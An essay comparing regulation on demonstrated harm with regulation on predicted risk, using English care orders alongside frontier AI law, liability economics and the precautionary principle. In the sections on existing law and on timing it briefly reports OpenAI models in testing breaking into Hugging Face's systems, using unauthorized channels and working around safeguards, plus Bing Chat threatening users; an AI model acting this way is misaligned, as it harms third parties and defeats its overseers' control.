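# Regulating on demonstrated past harm or on predicted future risk

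## Acting before harm and acting after it

Some legal rules take effect after harm has happened (ex post), when a court makes whoever caused an injury pay for it or punishes them. Others take effect beforehand (ex ante), when an official or a judge expects harm and wants to prevent it. Nearly every legal system uses both, but people disagree about how much to rely on each in two otherwise very different fields: the protection of children from their own families, and the regulation of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

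Suppose an English council asks a family judge to take a two-week-old girl away from her parents. Nobody has hurt her, but her father once broke an older child's arm. Her mother believes he has changed, and the social worker does not. If the judge refuses, the baby may suffer the same injury or a worse one, but if the judge agrees, she may grow up without parents who would have looked after her well.

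The United States government faced a similar question about software in June 2026. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, to cut off every foreign national from its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic shut both down for all customers to comply. Bloomberg called the order unprecedented (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). Anthropic said the order gave no details of the danger (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, 2026). The company believed that officials had learned of a way round Fable 5's safeguards. It said nobody had reported to it a bypass that led to a harmful result, though it had a great deal of money at stake. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols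 for these and future models, and report malicious activity (Sobhan, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, 2026). The department kept the option of reimposing them.

### What counts as evidence of harm

Harm here means damage to a person's body, mind, property or income. It counts as demonstrated once someone has shown that it happened and that the person, product or activity in question caused it. A risk is an estimate of how likely and how serious a future harm is. Every legal duty or power has a trigger, which is the fact that must exist before it takes effect. Hitting a cyclist triggers a driver's duty to pay him, and wanting to drive is enough to trigger the duty to hold a licence. The threshold criteria of the Children Act 1989 contain the trigger for an English care order. Some AI laws and bills use the amount of computation used to train a model, or what the model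 can do, as the trigger.

The standard of proof is how sure a court must be of a fact. In civil cases, including care proceedings, the fact need only be more likely than not. This standard doesn't set a minimum size for a risk. For example, a judge can be certain that a father broke his child's arm and still think he will probably never do it again.

People arguing about AI often confuse the question of when to regulate with the question of whether governments should worry about present harms or possible future catastrophes. *The False Choice in the Debate Over Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Tokson, Arbel and Lin, 2024) argues that they should worry about both, and notes that adversarial testing of a model can catch toxic output now and also reveal how easily people could manipulate it. The question of when to regulate is separate, because a government can act before or after either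 kind of harm. It can screen hiring software for bias before any employer uses it, without waiting for proof of harm, and it can leave catastrophes for the courts to deal with afterwards.

"Evidence of harm" is also ambiguous. It can mean that this actor has already done harm, as when a father has broken a child's arm or a model's output has persuaded a user to injure himself. It can mean that similar actors have done harm, as when researchers find that men with the father's history often hurt children again, or when criminals have used earlier models for fraud. Or it can mean only that this actor is able to do harm.

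Ability carries very different weight in the two fields. Any adult is strong enough to injure a baby, so a judge can learn nothing from a father's strength. But few people have the ability to find and exploit certain flaws in software, and regulators may reasonably take notice of a model that has it before anyone has misused it. The June order was contentious because of a dispute over how unusual the ability was. Anthropic had reviewed a demonstration in which the bypass was used to find a small number of minor flaws, all of them already known, and it replied that other public models could find them without a bypass. If that is right, the demonstration, like the father's strength, was almost no evidence of danger.

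### The legal tools in order of timing

Six tools cover most of what courts and regulators do about harm. The table runs from the earliest to the latest.

| Tool | Trigger | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Licence or approval | Someone wants to start an activity | A learner must pass a test before driving alone |
| Testing and reporting duty | Someone carries on an activity | A landlord in England must have an engineer check the gas boiler every year and must give the tenant the record |
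| Injunction | Someone threatens or continues a wrong | A court orders a builder to stop digging beside a neighbour's wall before the wall falls |
| Care order | A child suffers serious harm or is likely to | A court places a toddler in the council's care because her parents leave her alone at night |
| Damages | Someone has caused harm | A driver pays for a cyclist's broken leg and lost wages |
| Punishment | Someone has committed an offence | A court jails a man for assault |

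Legal measures divide only roughly into those that come before harm and those that come after it. A judge can make a care order or grant an injunction either before any injury or in response to one. Punishment always follows an offence, but the offence need not involve harm. A drunk driver who gets home without harming anyone has still committed a crime. Lawmakers can therefore use the criminal law to act early, by making the dangerous conduct itself an offence.

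Most fields use several of these tools together. A company may not sell a new medicine until a regulator has studied the trial results and approved it. Once the medicine is on sale, the company must report suspected side effects, the regulator can withdraw approval, and patients injured by the medicine can sue. This raises the question of whether a company that has satisfied the regulator should still be liable in court. *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation* (Schwartzstein and Shleifer, 2009) gives a reason to doubt that it should. Because courts make errors, firms cannot predict what litigation will cost them, and some will stay out of a market or drop an innovation that would have benefited the public. On this view, it may be worth the expense to gather information about risk in advance and use it to set safety standards, which can encourage an activity as well as restrain it.

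Damages also affect behavior before harm occurs, since a driver who expects to pay for accidents has a reason to avoid them. The economic analysis of whether to act before harm or after it starts from that incentive.

### Shavell's four factors

The standard account comes from Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School. His 1984 paper, *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, compared imposing liability after harm with setting safety rules before it, and named four considerations for choosing between them.

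Liability for harm works better than rules set in advance when the people who run an activity understand its dangers better than officials do, and rules work better when officials know more. Liability is a weak deterrent for a firm with too little money to pay for the harm it might cause, which economists call judgment-proof. Injurers may also escape suit because the harm is hard to trace to its source or is spread thinly over many people. Shavell (2008) explains in *Liability for Accidents* that the administrative costs of liability arise only when harm occurs, whereas a regulator usually incurs costs more often. But lawsuits are expensive, and by the estimates he cites, the system spends a dollar or more on administration for each dollar that reaches a victim.

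*A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) shows mathematically why the threat of a lawsuit can lead a party to take too little care. The party spends *x* on care, which lowers *p(x)*, the probability of an accident that does harm worth *h*. The socially best level of care minimizes *x + p(x)h*. But the party has assets of only *y* and faces a lawsuit only with probability *q*, so it minimizes *x + p(x) · q · min(h, y)*, where min(*h*, *y*) is the smaller of the harm and the assets. If a firm could do £100 million of harm but owns £10 million and has an even chance of escaping suit, an accident costs it £5 million on average, so it takes care as if the harm were a twentieth of its real size.

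When some injurers escape suit, courts can correct the incentive by raising damages. If half escape, doubling the award restores the right incentive, but not for a firm that could not have paid the original award. Compulsory insurance can partly fix this problem. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), which applies the idea to frontier AI, argues that premiums that follow risk make a firm pay for expected losses in advance and over time. It adds that the law has to require the insurance because a judgment-proof firm has no interest in covering liabilities it will never pay. Insurers must still estimate the risk, and AI has so far produced few disasters from which to estimate it.

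The regulator in Shavell's model knows the average danger but not how dangerous each party is, so he sets one standard for all. It suits the average case but is too strict for the safer parties and too lenient for the more dangerous ones. Regulation therefore works better than liability when injurers can rarely pay or are rarely sued, or when they are all about equally dangerous. In intermediate cases, using both is best. The regulator can then set a lower standard than he otherwise would, because the prospect of damages pushes the more dangerous parties to do more than the standard requires. Liability adds nothing to regulation when the chance of paying damages is too small to influence anyone.

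The father of the two-week-old girl knows far more than the council about what happens at home, which on the face of it favours leaving him alone until he does something wrong. But a family court hears evidence about this particular father rather than setting one standard for all fathers, so the regulator's main weakness in the model matters less, although the evidence may still be poor. The difficulties of payment and suit all favour acting early. Money cannot make good a baby's brain injury, few parents could pay large damages anyway, and a baby can neither sue nor tell anyone what happened. Prison is still a deterrent, but if two adults were in the house, a court may be unable to tell which of them did it. Administrative cost favours waiting, because inspecting every home with a baby in it would be enormously expensive. Few people would accept such inspections either, so councils have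 to pick out the families that worry them. The model also treats the claim of parents and children to live together only as one more cost.

*Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) describes a vast gap in expertise between the leading AI companies and everyone else, including regulators, courts and academic specialists. In Shavell's terms, this gap favours liability. But Ramakrishnan argues that the prospect of lawsuits discourages companies from investigating the risks of their models and disclosing what they find. Shavell's basic model assumes that each party knows how much harm it could do, but a company discouraged from investigating may never find out.

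The largest harms would also bankrupt a developer. Ramakrishnan adds that a company facing a ruinous judgment might gamble on even riskier projects, hoping to earn enough to survive. Plaintiffs may struggle to find expert witnesses, since many of the people with the right knowledge used to work for the companies or depend on them for access to the models. Administrative cost is less of an obstacle than it is with families, because only a handful of companies work at the frontier and supervising them is manageable.

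Ramakrishnan concludes that governments need rules in advance alongside liability for negligence, the failure to take reasonable care. In 2024 he thought such rules might be premature. He changed his mind because, in his view, highly dangerous capabilities were now emerging, although they had not yet caused a catastrophe. His conclusion fits Shavell's factors best for very large harms. When a chatbot libels someone, by contrast, the victim knows whom to sue and the company can pay, so liability may be mostly sufficient. Setting rules in advance is also difficult, because the regulator in Shavell's model at least knows the average risk, and nobody knows it for frontier models.

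### What families can teach about models

Acting before harm occurs requires predicting it, and three terms help describe these predictions. A base rate is how common an outcome is in the group a case belongs to, such as how often fathers who have injured one child injure another. A false positive is a prediction of harm that would not have happened, as when a judge removes a baby from parents who would have kept her safe, or an official blocks a model that nobody would have misused. A false negative is a failure to predict harm that does happen, as when a judge sends a baby home and her father injures her, or a company releases a model that criminals then use in an attack. People usually discover false negatives but rarely discover false positives, because once a judge has removed a child, nobody can observe how her parents would have treated her.

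Child protection cases can show AI regulators how a legal system acts on predictions. Judges in these cases have long had to decide which past facts a prediction may rest on, how sure they must be of those facts, and who bears the loss when the prediction is wrong. AI regulators face much the same problems.

The comparison is much weaker on accuracy. Researchers can follow thousands of broadly similar families for years and count how often harm occurred, but frontier models are few and change quickly. A developer may replace a model before anyone has learned much about the harm it does. The new model may have abilities that no earlier one had, so a base rate drawn from old models may not hold for it. A developer can also test its model as often as it likes before release, whereas a court cannot do this with a father. The scale of the consequences differs too. A care order governs one child,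 but the order of June 2026 took away a product that, by Anthropic's count, had reached hundreds of millions of people. A flaw in such a product would also reach all of them.

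## The case for waiting until harm has been shown

Someone who thinks the law should wait for harm would leave the two-week-old girl with her parents, and would have left Fable 5 on sale in June 2026. If the father then hurt her, or a criminal used the model to break into a hospital's computers, a court could work out who had done what, and lawmakers would know which problem to solve.

Mani Basharzad, a research associate at the Institute of Economic Affairs, a free-market think tank in London, holds a nearly pure form of this view on AI. In August 2026, Townhall, a conservative American outlet, quoted his recommendation that "we should do nothing about AI." He objects to rules based on effects that AI could have rather than effects it is having.

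Few people go that far. Most who want to wait are waiting for something short of an injury, such as proof that a model has a dangerous ability or a reliable way to test for one. They make largely the same arguments as Basharzad, but some of those arguments support a much shorter wait than his.

### Real harm shows what to fix

Nobody knows in advance exactly what harms a new technology will cause, as Bronwyn Howell observed in an interview with the American Enterprise Institute. A legislature that regulates before those harms appear may guard against the wrong thing. After a plane crash, by contrast, investigators can find the part that failed, and airlines can replace it on every aircraft of that type.

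In August 2024, Zoe Lofgren, then the senior Democrat on the US House science committee, made a version of this argument against SB 1047, a bill before California's legislature to make developers of the largest models take precautions against catastrophe. In a letter to state senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, she complained that it concentrated on "hypothetical existential risks" and largely ignored demonstrable ones such as discrimination, misinformation and nonconsensual deepfakes (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She also wrote that the science of testing models was too immature to support the bill, because developers would have to follow official guidance that did not yet exist and had no standard test to determine with confidence whether a model might cause the harms the bill described. Eight House Democrats, including Lofgren, later wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom and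 predicted "very little public safety benefit" from the bill, Government Technology reported.

Her point about testing is the stronger of the two. If the law requires a developer to rule out a catastrophe and no test can do so, the developer must either guess or give up. But better tests would remove this objection, and producing them doesn't require anyone to be injured.

Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued in *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst* (2024) that governments should depart from existing rules only once they understand AI's marginal risk. This is the risk AI adds to what existing computer systems make possible. He wrote that many people had thought GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, too dangerous to release, but that far more powerful models had since been in use for years with little effect on security. He added that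 deepfakes had not distorted the 2024 presidential election in any meaningful way, despite fears that they would.

Those false alarms are a good reason to doubt the next alarm, but poor evidence about a model with new abilities. Researchers can also study marginal risk without waiting for a crime, by giving some volunteers an AI system and others a search engine, setting both groups the same task, and comparing the results.

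But researchers need information to study, and developers hold most of it. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the example of Bing Chat, a Microsoft assistant that threatened some users in February 2023. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause. The paper concludes that when governments put off transparency rules for lack of evidence, they make the evidence harder to get. This seems right, and it considerably limits the argument from ignorance. Regulators who can't foresee a harm will struggle to write a good safety standard, but they can still require companies to report what they find.

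Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, objecting mainly that it singled out models by their cost and size, when smaller specialized models might prove equally dangerous. People who want to wait for harm often cite him because he said that any California approach must rest on "empirical evidence and science", but he never really advocated waiting. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe", and a year later he signed a successor bill, SB 53.

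### Whether there would be time to legislate

Waiting makes sense only if the evidence arrives while governments can still use it. Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst, defended that assumption in *The Timing of AI Regulation*, published on his blog Hyperdimensional while SB 1047 was pending. He wanted lawmakers to wait until someone had demonstrated the potential for catastrophe more clearly, and said he wouldn't necessarily be shocked if someone did so soon.

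For a delay to be disastrous, Ball argued, three things would all have to be true:

1. Models would have to leap from doing little harm to being capable of catastrophe.
2. The dangerous models would have to be out of control. Their developers might supervise them badly or release them for anyone to download, a rival might soon release an equivalent, or a malicious group might build its own.
3. Politicians would have to remain indifferent while this happened, probably over six to 18 months.

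He found the leap believable, because the damage from a cyberattack depends more on the size of the target than on the attacker's skill. He doubted the rest. A company that runs a model on its own computers can watch for misuse and cut off offenders, and he didn't think a firm with investors and employees would knowingly give away a catastrophic model. As for politicians, he pointed out how quickly the federal government had taken control of daily life during the pandemic.

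This argument is careful, but its third condition is too strict. Legislators can be alarmed and still fail to agree on a bill in time. After the elections of November 2026, Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, still expected a strong standalone AI bill to be hard to pass, although he reported that four in five Americans wanted safety rules even if they slowed development. Ball's reassurance about developers also dealt mainly with customers who misuse a model. In July 2026 OpenAI's own models, with no customer involved, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was testing them internally.

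Ball has changed his position as the models have improved. He supported SB 53 in 2025 because he was impressed by the abilities of new "reasoning" models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. No catastrophe had occurred, so his position was much closer to that of people who would act on predicted risk than to Basharzad's. He has since joined OpenAI to build a team on frontier policy, as he announced on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, so he now has an interest in the outcome that he did not have when he wrote about SB 1047.

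### Probabilities that nobody can check

A prediction might justify acting early if it came with a reliable probability. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue that no one has such a probability for human extinction caused by AI. They give their reasons in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in 2024 in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology.

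They argue that forecasters have three ways to convince a sceptic. Forecasters can count past cases, as a car insurer does with similar drivers, but no past event resembles extinction by AI. They can calculate from a theory, as astronomers do when they estimate the frequency of large asteroid impacts from that of small ones, but no comparable theory covers technology and politics. Or they can ask people to trust their judgment, but those judgments differ widely. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction by AI before 2100 at 3 per cent, while the median among people with a record of accurate forecasting was 0.38 per cent. The more worried experts' estimates were at least a hundred times those of the less worried forecasters, even after the two groups had spent months trying to persuade each other.

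A good record on ordinary questions doesn't show that a forecaster is reliable about rare disasters. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and a second who does the same but never goes below 1 per cent. The second can overstate the probability of a one-in-a-million disaster by a factor of 10,000. But if true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two forecasts differ on only about one event in a hundred, and each difference barely worsens the second forecaster's record.

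If his floor is *ε*, the expected difference between the two forecasters' average scores under the logarithmic rule, a standard way of scoring forecasts, is of the order of *ε²*. Random variation in an average over *N* forecasts shrinks in proportion to 1/√*N*, so it takes roughly 1/*ε⁴* forecasts to detect the difference. With a floor of 1 per cent, that is about a hundred million forecasts.

All this is a convincing reason not to treat 3 per cent as a measurement, but a weaker reason to wait, because if nobody can calibrate the probability, nobody can show that it is low either. Narayanan and Kapoor also forecast that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, which nobody can check either. They argue that people who want to restrict freedom must justify their estimates first. But they also say that governments should act on the risk, and recommend policies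 that would help on balance even if the risk turned out to be negligible.

Their argument hardly applies to child protection, where researchers have plenty of past cases to count. It is also weaker for AI-assisted fraud or hacking, which have already happened, than for extinction.

Lofgren, Casado, and Narayanan and Kapoor made these arguments in 2024, so they were not judging the events of 2026. Casado was still arguing for a focus on marginal risk in 2025, on a podcast from his firm, a16z. In *Advancing Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, Narayanan joined Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2025) in calling for policy built on evidence, a broader position than opposition to early rules.

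### No restraint without a wrong

Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on the regulator because, they write, the state in a liberal democracy should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Similarly, criminal courts don't convict a man of assault just because most men with his history commit one. A coalition opposing SB 1047 applied this idea to developers in NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), complaining that the bill regulated "model development instead of misuse", so its burdens would fall on companies that had done nothing wrong.

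Some parents and family lawyers make the same objection to care orders, where far more is at stake. They say nobody should lose a child for harm that nobody has done. A mother who has never hurt anyone may lose her baby because of the man she lives with, or because a psychologist thinks she will neglect the child in a few years. A man accused of assault can show that he was somewhere else at the time, but she can't offer that kind of evidence about something that hasn't happened yet. For many parents, losing a child would be worse than prison, yet family courts use the civil standard of proof, which is lower than the standard the state must meet to jail someone for a crime, beyond reasonable doubt. If the child is adopted, the mother never gets the chance to prove the prediction wrong.

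In law, a care order protects the child and does not punish the parent. That is the usual reply to this objection, but it doesn't make the mother's loss any smaller. A better reply is that the objection leaves out the baby, who also has a claim against the state to stop someone from breaking her arm. If the judge waits for proof of harm, it will come only after she has been injured.

The objection is therefore strongest when no one in the family has done anything wrong, for instance when the prediction rests on a mother's learning disability or her own childhood in care. It is much weaker in the case of the father in the example, who has already broken another child's arm. The mother's case is harder. She has injured nobody, but she may lose her daughter because she believes the father and the social worker doesn't.

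Companies have a weaker claim than parents. The state doesn't accuse anyone of wrongdoing when it requires a driving test or approval for a medicine. Having to test a product costs a company money, which is far less serious than losing a child. The principle matters more when a rule stops ordinary people from using or publishing something. Lofgren feared that SB 1047 would do this to open models, which anyone can download and modify. She wrote that developers would stop releasing these models if the original developers were held responsible for what strangers did with them.

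### Benefits nobody sees

A patient injured by a drug can complain, but one who dies because a better drug arrived two years late will probably never know that the delay killed her, and neither will her family. Opponents of early regulation say that delaying AI also does harm that goes unnoticed, and that officials who hear only from the injured will be too cautious.

Reason's *Democrats and Republicans Both Want To Regulate AI* (2026) applies this to a bill from Senator Josh Hawley, which would require frontier developers to give the Energy Department detailed information before they deploy a model. The magazine says that the department could then nationalize technology it judged too dangerous, and that fewer people would try to advance a field in which success might mean losing their company. Ball, debating the physicist Max Tegmark on a programme that Shapira hosted, objected to an agency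 that would approve AI models as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. He said it would "stave off a lot of wonderful possibilities". He also told 80,000 Hours he worries that early controls could lock society into a bad arrangement and so bring about the future they were meant to prevent.

Lofgren offered one of the few concrete examples of a lost benefit: Meta had decided not to release some advanced models in Europe because of the rules there. Examples like this are useful but need care, since a company that wants a rule changed has a reason to blame the rule. Anyone who demands evidence of harm before the state acts should also provide evidence of lost benefits, since their own case would otherwise rest on speculation too.

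Casado's own examples count against his argument. He wrote that AI had already produced cars that drive more safely than people and computers that diagnose better than doctors. But California requires permits before companies carry passengers in driverless cars, and the Food and Drug Administration reviews many diagnostic programs before companies may sell them. Early rules may have slowed both technologies, but they didn't prevent either. Schwartzstein and Shleifer argued that safety standards can even encourage an activity. Where rules do destroy benefits, a ban on training large models could destroy far more than a duty to publish test results.

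People on both sides of this debate may have a financial interest in it. Fortune (2024) reported that Casado admitted that as a venture capitalist he "clearly" had a bias and should not drive the conversation. Large developers may also gain from regulation if it imposes costs that their smaller rivals can't afford. These interests don't show that anyone's argument is wrong, but they are a reason to ask for figures.

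### The laws already in force

Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, told POLITICO in September 2026 that existing law might be enough, although an attack on his company two months earlier had given him more reason than most to want new rules. "I'm not even sure that we need to reinvent the wheel," he said (quoted in Townhall, 2026). He thought the legal system already dealt well with cyberattacks, and that the task was mostly to enforce the law and adapt it to AI. He wanted penalties to reflect both the damage an attack causes and the risk it poses to society.

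Delangue's view deserves a hearing because he speaks as a victim, although his business also depends on open models and might suffer under new rules. Adapting existing law would be difficult because American computer-crime law mainly punishes people who break in on purpose. In July OpenAI's models communicated through unauthorized channels and worked around their developers' safeguards, so a prosecutor might struggle to find a person who intended the attack. A negligence claim would be easier because it doesn't require intent.

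AI companies are already being sued. In January 2026 Google and Character.ai, which makes a role-playing chatbot, agreed to settle a claim by Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son had used the chatbot heavily and died by suicide. Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission from 2021 to 2025, points out that judges have allowed several other cases to proceed past their first stage. She writes that product liability, negligence, consumer protection and criminal law already apply to AI companies, whatever their executives may imply. But she doesn't think these laws are enough, and she also wants Congress to consider mandatory testing and independent supervision.

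Liability also still has the weaknesses that Shavell identified, since a catastrophe could cost more than any developer owns and victims may be unable to trace the harm. Lawfare's *The Developing Law of AI Regulation* lists the features of AI that make liability hard to apply: the harms tend to be systemic and widespread, their causes are difficult to prove, and people want remedies for some of them while they are still only risks. AI agents could make causes even harder to prove. Jordi Weinstock of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told Harvard Magazine that one agent may divide a job among thousands of others, and that afterwards no person can easily reconstruct which decision led to the damage.

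Another problem with using existing law as an argument for waiting is that much of it applies before harm occurs. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, prefers to govern AI through the laws of each industry, and an author at Australia's Productivity Commission has argued that most uses of AI are already regulated. Under such laws, a company may need approval before it sells software that reads X-rays, and regulators supervise banks that have not lost anyone's money. A person can therefore consistently oppose any new law for AI and still want officials to act before anyone is hurt. But such a person can't easily explain how to handle general-purpose models, whose dangers may not belong to any one industry.

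### Following the harm

In October 2026 a legal scholar proposed a "harm-centered approach" to AI, which Homeland Security News Wire's *How Should AI Be Regulated?* presented with the advice to "follow the harm". The proposal starts from the interests that AI can threaten, including privacy, autonomy, equality and safety, and uses them to decide what duties companies should have. It is not a call to wait, although the phrase makes it sound like one. The scholar thinks laws aimed at one technology at a time, such as the federal Take It Down Act on nonconsensual intimate images, are crucial but leave a patchwork.

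Lawmakers in this scheme use harm to decide what to protect. Harm need not occur before a duty applies, so the scheme is compatible with requiring companies to assess foreseeable harm before they release a product. Before launching a chatbot for teenagers, for example, a company would have to assess whether it might encourage unhealthy dependence, whereas Basharzad's approach would not require this until a teenager had become dependent on it.

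## The case for acting on predicted risk

If the law requires proof of harm, it cannot act until somebody has been hurt. A family court that followed this rule could not protect a baby until it had evidence of an injury, such as an X-ray of a broken arm. People who want the law to act sooner think that victims should not always have to be hurt first.

The case for acting on predicted risk is strongest for harms that nobody can undo. A driver can pay for an injured cyclist's lost wages, but no payment can bring back a patient who died because criminals shut down a hospital's computers. Some decisions about AI are also permanent, such as publishing a model for anyone to download, because the developer can't take back the copies.

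Waiting for proof is also a problem when harm appears long after its cause, because more people are exposed while researchers look for it. Justice Stevens (1980), in *Industrial Union Department, AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute*, cited a Senate committee's 1970 estimate that 20,000 of 50,000 people who had done insulation work were likely to die of asbestosis, lung cancer or mesothelioma. A ban that year would have done little for them, since the asbestos fibres were already in their lungs.

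In child protection, the argument is that the state should be able to act before a child is injured. English law accepts this, so a judge can make a care order for a child who has not yet been harmed but is likely to suffer serious harm. Sending the two-week-old girl home to see whether her father hurts her would use her to test him, and her first injury could be serious.

Tokson and colleagues add a practical reason for regulating AI early. Once a first set of rules exists, lawmakers can amend it when a new danger appears instead of writing a law from scratch. That would matter a good deal if Ball is wrong about how much time lawmakers will have.

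These arguments show that waiting can allow harm, but not that any particular prediction is good enough to act on. Acting can also be irreversible, as adoption by another family normally is.

### Why harm may be hard to see

Casper and colleagues argue that the existing evidence on AI is skewed, so a government that relies on it will overlook some dangers altogether, even if it is willing to act as soon as enough evidence arrives.

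Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, stayed silent about Bing Chat, and ordinary legal advice encourages such silence. Casper and colleagues quote a guide that warns businesses about engineers who report a design flaw by email, because an opposing lawyer may later show the email to a jury. Ramakrishnan has a similar worry about lawsuits. If both are right, relying on liability alone can reduce the evidence that liability depends on.

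Some harms are also much easier to measure than others. A developer can easily check whether a model insults an ethnic group, and can train it not to. It is harder to detect a model that never insults anyone but still associates some groups with worse qualities, and researchers keep finding such associations in models trained to stop the insults. Standard tests may not help. A 2024 study by Ren and others, cited by Casper and colleagues, found that many tests meant to measure harmlessness mostly reflected a model's general capability. A developer could therefore improve its safety score just by building a more powerful model.

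The first disaster of its kind has no earlier record of harm to warn of it. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine missions before it broke apart in 1986, and Casper and colleagues say this success contributed to engineers' neglect of safety warnings. Nine successes were weaker evidence of safety than they may have seemed, because a spacecraft with a one-in-ten chance of disaster on every launch would still complete nine missions in a row about 39 per cent of the time.

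The evidence of harm may also depend on who does the research and who pays for it. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organizations with the most papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2023. Casper and colleagues also cite work by Abdalla and Abdalla, who found that most academic computer scientists they examined had at some point worked for large technology companies or taken their money. Researchers may miss harms that fall on people unlike themselves, such as caste discrimination in India.

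The point about disclosure is the most convincing part of this argument because it specifies what information is missing and who has it. The point about funding is weaker. A company's money doesn't make a finding false, and some people have incentives to emphasize risk. A researcher who studies catastrophic risk may attract more grants by finding evidence of it, and a developer may want customers to hear that its model is frighteningly powerful.

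A regulator also can't tell from skewed evidence how large the hidden danger is. If companies report only some of their accidents, the true number is higher than the records show, but the difference could be two or two thousand. Casper and colleagues accept that thin evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone rules about what developers may do with their models, but not rules about documenting and reporting what they do.

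### The comparison with tobacco and fossil fuels

Casper and colleagues also think that calls for more evidence have a bad history. Drawing on *Merchants of Doubt*, by the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, they describe how industries paid for biased research on tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change, and then insisted that the science was too uncertain for governments to act. They print three unlabelled quotations that are hard to tell apart and invite the reader to guess the sources. One comes from a cancer doctor who testified to Congress about tobacco in 1965, one from Fred Singer's 1990 paper against drastic action on the climate, and one from Lofgren and her colleagues on SB 1047.

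This is effective rhetoric, but it proves little about AI. People ask for more evidence when they want to stall, but also when the evidence is thin. The wording of such requests is informative only if we know how often they came before a real disaster and how often before a false alarm, and a few notorious examples can't show that.

Tobacco is also a poor match because, by the time of the doctor's testimony, the industry was disputing a harm that researchers had already demonstrated. The US Surgeon General had concluded in 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer. Even Basharzad could accept the lesson that companies shouldn't be allowed to deny proof. Ozone and climate are closer to the AI case because scientists predicted the damage before anyone had detected it, and the prediction led people to look for it.

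The comparison does justify checking who is making an argument. Casper and colleagues found that a 2024 call for evidence-based AI policy, an earlier version of the article by Bommasani and others, didn't disclose the business ties of five of its 17 authors. One was a vice president at Meta. A note added later said that several authors had unlisted affiliations, but didn't name them. Narayanan, who also signed the call, was not one of the five. Readers should have been told about these ties, but they don't refute the article.

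### Better safe than sorry

The precautionary principle turns the advice to be "better safe than sorry" into a rule for governments. It has many versions, and people who argue about it are often defending one and attacking another. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* contrasts two well-known statements:

- **The weak version** comes from the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. Where serious or irreversible damage threatens, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against it.
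- **The strong version** comes from a 1998 meeting of scientists, lawyers, officials and environmentalists at Wingspread in Wisconsin. When an activity threatens health or the environment, the state should take precautions even if nobody has fully established cause and effect, and whoever proposes the activity must bear the burden of proof.

The weak version of the precautionary principle only rules out using scientific uncertainty as a reason for doing nothing, and few people object to it. The strong version also covers lesser harms, and it requires a developer to show that a model is safe instead of requiring a regulator to show that it is dangerous.

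Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, is the best-known critic of the strong version of the precautionary principle. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), he agrees that governments shouldn't demand certainty of harm and that even a low risk may justify regulation. But he argues that the strong version, taken seriously, forbids every option, because it prohibits risky steps and both regulating and not regulating create risks.

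In the baby's case, sending her home might lead to an injury, so the father would have to prove that she will be safe with him. But taking her away might also harm her, so the council would have to prove that removal is safe. Neither can prove that, and the judge can't avoid the decision by adjourning, because the baby has to sleep somewhere that night.

Sunstein thinks people miss this because they look at only some of the risks. They feel losses more strongly than missed gains, and they worry about dangers that come easily to mind. Plane crashes alarm the public, for example, while heat waves get little attention.

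Sachs replies in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics* that moving the burden of proof makes firms research the dangers of their products before anyone is harmed, without requiring anyone to eliminate all risk or ignore trade-offs. Drug regulation shows that this can work, since companies must supply the evidence and regulators still approve drugs with serious side effects. But someone must first decide which side bears the burden, which is fairly easy when a company wants to sell something new and much harder when a mother wants to take her own baby home.

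### A version for catastrophes

Another way to escape Sunstein's objection is to keep the principle for catastrophes. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner does this with maximin, a rule that compares the worst outcome of each option and picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Used everywhere, maximin is absurdly timid. It prefers a choice that pays 7 or 6 to one that pays 15 or 5, even if the 5 is very unlikely. Gardiner therefore applies it only when four conditions hold:

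1. Nobody can estimate the probabilities with any confidence.
2. The people deciding care relatively little about what they could gain beyond the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
3. The other options could have unacceptable outcomes.
4. The feared outcomes are realistic.

Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism of the forecasts unintentionally helps to show that the risk of extinction from AI meets the first condition. Anyone who expects as much from AI as Casado does will find the second harder to accept. The third is also a problem, because it requires the cautious option to be tolerable. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that restricting AI would probably make extinction more likely, the cautious option could also end in extinction, and maximin would no longer give a reason to prefer caution.

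The baby's case doesn't meet the conditions either. Researchers can estimate how often violent fathers injure another child, and growing up with her own parents is far more than a minor gain. Under Gardiner's version, the judge would therefore weigh the two dangers in the ordinary way.

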